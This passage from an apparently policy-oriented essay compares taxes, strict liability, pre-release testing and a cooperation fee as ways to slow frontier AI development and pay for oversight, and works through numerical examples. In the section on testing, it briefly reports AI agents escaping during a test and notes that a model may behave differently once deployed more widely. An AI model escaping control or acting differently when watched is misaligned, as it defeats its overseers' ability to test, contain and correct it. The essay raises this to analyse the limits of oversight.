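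| Electricity used by data centres | All computing there, including work unrelated to AI | Move to another state or country |
| Profits above a threshold | No particular use of compute | Restructure, or report profits elsewhere |

A tax on paid use of AI is the least suitable for slowing development. Faivre and Cen point out that it doesn't cover the training of new models. It would also make serving customers less profitable relative to capability research, so a lab with a nearly fixed pool of compute might shift some of it to the research the government wanted to slow. However, the lab would also lose some of the revenue that pays for new chips, which would tend to slow development.

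Electricity use is easy to measure because utilities already meter it, and Virginia's legislature has approved what seems to be the first US tax tied directly to how much electricity data centres use. However, metering doesn't distinguish training from serving customers, or safety research from capability research. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock. It would give the public a share of the profits, but it would give companies little reason to slow down or take more care, because the tax wouldn't depend on what they do next.

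Companies may pass a tax on to their customers. Faivre and Cen note that a corrective tax can work this way, since higher prices reduce demand. Passing the tax on is a bigger problem if the aim is to make AI companies' owners pay for the damage.

Even a tax that didn't slow AI development could pay for oversight. For 2026, Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at the US standards agency, NIST, including up to $10 million for the government's AI testing centre. A 1 percent levy on the four companies' capital spending would raise more than 100 times that $55 million. A tax can also pass the Senate with a simple majority, unlike most other AI rules, and an existing agency could collect it. The money would reach regulators only if the law reserved it for them.

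### Making developers pay for the harm they cause

Negligence law controls only care, so in the example it would have the same effect as required care, and the developer would still choose speed 3. But strict liability would make the developer slow down. It also encourages safety research that no court could evaluate, because the developer saves money whenever the research prevents an accident.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed strict liability for advanced AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would treat training and deploying such systems as abnormally dangerous activities. US courts already hold people responsible for the harm such activities cause, however careful they were. The standard example is blasting with explosives.

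The obvious objection is that no company can pay for a catastrophe. Suppose the harm in the example comes as a rare disaster that is more likely at higher speeds, and the developer can pay for only part of the damage:

- If it can pay for less than a quarter, it chooses speed 3 without care, as if it faced no liability.
- If it can pay for between a quarter and three quarters, it takes care but still chooses speed 3.
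- If it can pay for more than three quarters, it takes care and slows to speed 2.

A cap on liability therefore removes the incentive to slow down before it removes the incentive to take care. In this example, a lab that could pay for only a tenth of the damage would have neither incentive.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion for a developer deciding when to release a system. If its liability can't exceed its revenue, the developer may release a fairly risky system to everyone without first testing it on a small group. Suppose a system would earn 100 and has a 10 percent chance of causing 2,000 in harm. The expected harm is 200, but the developer expects to pay only 10, so it releases the system.

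Weil's main reply is to make companies pay for near misses. If an accident shows that a developer risked a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1,000 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 billion. If the court added $100 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, which a large lab could pay, the developer would face the full $10 billion expected cost in advance.

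This works only if a smaller accident is likely to come first and the danger isn't too great. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, the punitive damages would have to be $10 trillion. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. The US Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the ordinary damages, but those in the example are 1,000 times the ordinary damages.

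Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer charges before any harm happens, so a developer pays for taking risks even if the harm would bankrupt it. But insurers can't pay for the largest catastrophes either. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in a new version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also mention recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI from companies' liability policies. Liability is therefore best suited to accidents that companies can pay for. It can also reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but mostly when the same precautions prevent both.

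### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

A government could charge developers for a system's expected harm before they release it. A developer that has to pay 200 in advance won't release a system that earns 100, and limited liability no longer protects it from the charge. Guerreiro and colleagues show that such a tax leads to the socially best decisions if everyone agrees about the risk.

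But people disagree widely about the risks of AI. Suppose the regulator thinks the system has a 10 percent chance of doing harm and the developer thinks it has a 0.5 percent chance. Even with unlimited liability, the developer expects to pay only 10, so it releases the system. The regulator could raise the charge to make up for this optimism, but it would need to know what the developer believes, and the developer would have an incentive to exaggerate its concern to lower the charge.

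Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that Pigouvian taxes are unworkable for AI, but their own formulas suggest that this is too strong for a tax paid in advance, at least for decisions about release. The regulator sets that tax from its own estimate of the harm, so the developer's optimism affects only its estimate of the harm it would suffer itself. With N households, that harm is one part in N + 1 of the total, which is negligible in a large country. The practical objections are stronger. The developer would have to pay huge sums for harms that usually never happen, and a regulator that can estimate the expected harm well enough to tax it could simply refuse permission.

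They recommend testing and approval instead, much as governments regulate medicines. If the regulator is too uncertain to allow a full release, it first lets a small group use the system. It then approves or withdraws the system based on the test results, so it doesn't need to know what the developer believes. In the example, the regulator would refuse an untested system because society would lose 200 to gain 100. If a small test reveals whether the system is harmful, society has a 90 percent chance of gaining 100 and otherwise loses almost nothing, so the average gain is about 90.

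A ban on only the most dangerous systems would achieve much less. In the model, the developer holds a system back only if the harm to the developer itself would exceed the revenue from that system. The regulator and the developer therefore already agree on holding back the very worst systems, but they disagree about a wide range of less extreme ones.

The two versions of the paper differ on how well testing works. In the earlier version, the developer also chooses how far the new system goes beyond existing technology. Approval leads to the right decision about each system, but under fairly general conditions the developer still builds systems that are too ambitious. The regulator could threaten to reject anything more ambitious than the social optimum, but the developer won't believe the threat, because once it has paid for a system that passes its tests, rejecting that system would waste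 something useful. In the 2026 version, testing and approval achieve the social optimum, but the main model leaves out the choice of how ambitious to be.

An approval process therefore works well for deciding what to release but less well for controlling how fast labs advance. Tinbergen's rule applies here too, since policymakers would need a separate limit on how ambitious development can be.

Testing also has to be safe and informative. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the regulator can undo a small release and learn something from it about the long-term harm. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example. This approach fits misuse by customers fairly well, but it fits loss of control much less well because a model can escape during the test, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A model that behaves well in a small release might also behave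 differently once it has more opportunities.

### Rules about which technology to develop

When a technology turns out to be harmful, a government can ban it or make its developers pay for the harm. In his paper on the direction of innovation, Gans finds that liability often works better than restrictions imposed in advance. In the earlier illustration, a harmful technology was worth abandoning after one improvement but worth keeping after two, when a ban would lose a net gain of 5. A developer liable for the harm would drop the technology in the first case and keep it in the second, so the regulator would not need to know how far the research had come.

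Liability also affects researchers before anyone knows which technology is harmful. They earn less from a technology that may later lead to large liability payments, so they have a reason to consider the danger when choosing what to work on. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, Gans found in 2025 that an unrestricted tax set in advance can also achieve the best outcome. Their own result differs because the developers and regulators in their model disagree about the risk.

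Government bans and standards have redirected research too. Gans cites leaded petrol and the refrigerant freon. Regulation moved companies to alternatives that cost more at the time, and it encouraged the research that made them practical. In both cases people could see the damage and stop it, but the case for waiting and charging for harm afterwards is much weaker when the first serious harm might be permanent.

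### A fee on cooperation between labs

Taxes and liability need a government with power over every lab. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a charge that labs would pay voluntarily. An independent organisation would match labs that could gain from sharing compute, data or research results without undermining their competitive positions. It would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research. Labs would accept the fee if it cost less than finding a partner and negotiating alone. A lab that went around the organisation would lose access to future deals, which is a serious threat when there are few possible partners.

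Cooperation makes the labs more capable, so it also brings the danger closer. Kapelko sets the fee equal to the expected harm from this acceleration:

fee = λ × e^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1) / μ

Here λ is the rate at which researchers learn about safety, τ is the time left until deployment, D is the damage from a disaster, k − 1 is the proportional gain from the deal, and μ is the rate at which the labs' value grows. Suppose two labs worth $1 trillion each gain 5 percent from a deal, their value grows by 50 percent a year, λ is 0.2 a year, and deployment is five years away. The deal brings deployment forward by about 0.2 years and raises the probability of disaster by about 1.5 percentage points. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the fee is about $15 billion. The labs would pay that for a gain of $100 billion.

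Under the same formula, the fee exceeds the labs' gain once the damage passes about $7 trillion, so they won't make the deal. That may be the right outcome, since cooperation would do more harm than good, but the fee then raises no money for alignment research and the labs keep racing. The mechanism therefore works best for disasters much smaller than the ones Kapelko wants to prevent.

Kapelko finds that with enough deals, and research that adds little to capability, the fund could make it no longer rational for labs to deploy AI at an expected loss. If too much of the funded work speeds up capability, the plan fails however many deals there are. He would therefore fund only projects whose results have a low correlation with capability, using the measure from *Safetywashing*. That measure doesn't show whether a project speeds up development, so the fund could still support projects that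 do.

### When one lever is out of reach

A government may be unable to check whether a lab is working on safety. Faivre and Cen consider lower taxes for companies whose systems do well on safety benchmarks, but warn that companies may pass the benchmarks without reducing the underlying risk much. Suppose the developer in the example pays a tax of 60 per unit of speed, or 20 if it has a safety label. If it must take care to get the label, it does so, chooses speed 2 and earns 90. If it can get the label without taking care, it earns 120 at the same speed, and society's net value falls from 90 to 40. A flat tax of 60 would also give a net value of 40, but the government would collect more money and nobody would rely on a false label.

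Money for safety can still help if it goes to people whose work the funder can judge. A government could run its own laboratory or pay universities for particular methods and tests, then give the results to every developer. This avoids asking a company which of its projects count as safety. But it requires access to frontier models, which only the companies can provide, and government researchers would know less about the newest systems than company staff do.

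The opposite problem arises when a country can invest in safety but rivals abroad won't slow down. A tax on domestic compute might then move development to another country instead of preventing it. Suppose careful developers at home cause 20 units of harm per unit of speed and careless ones abroad cause 60. Cutting one unit of speed at home raises total harm if more than a third of a unit reappears abroad. Taxing the purchase of AI services at home, wherever the company trained the model, would give companies less reason to move. But such a tax falls on customers and misses capability research.

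In this case, safety research is more useful than a unilateral slowdown because rivals can adopt its results. If developers abroad took the same precautions, they would also cause harm of 20 per unit, and slowing down at home would reduce total harm unless all the lost development moved abroad. But those developers would have to be willing to pay for the precautions. A country that wants to slow down later therefore has a reason to make its safety methods cheap to use now, and to share those that don't also make models more capable.
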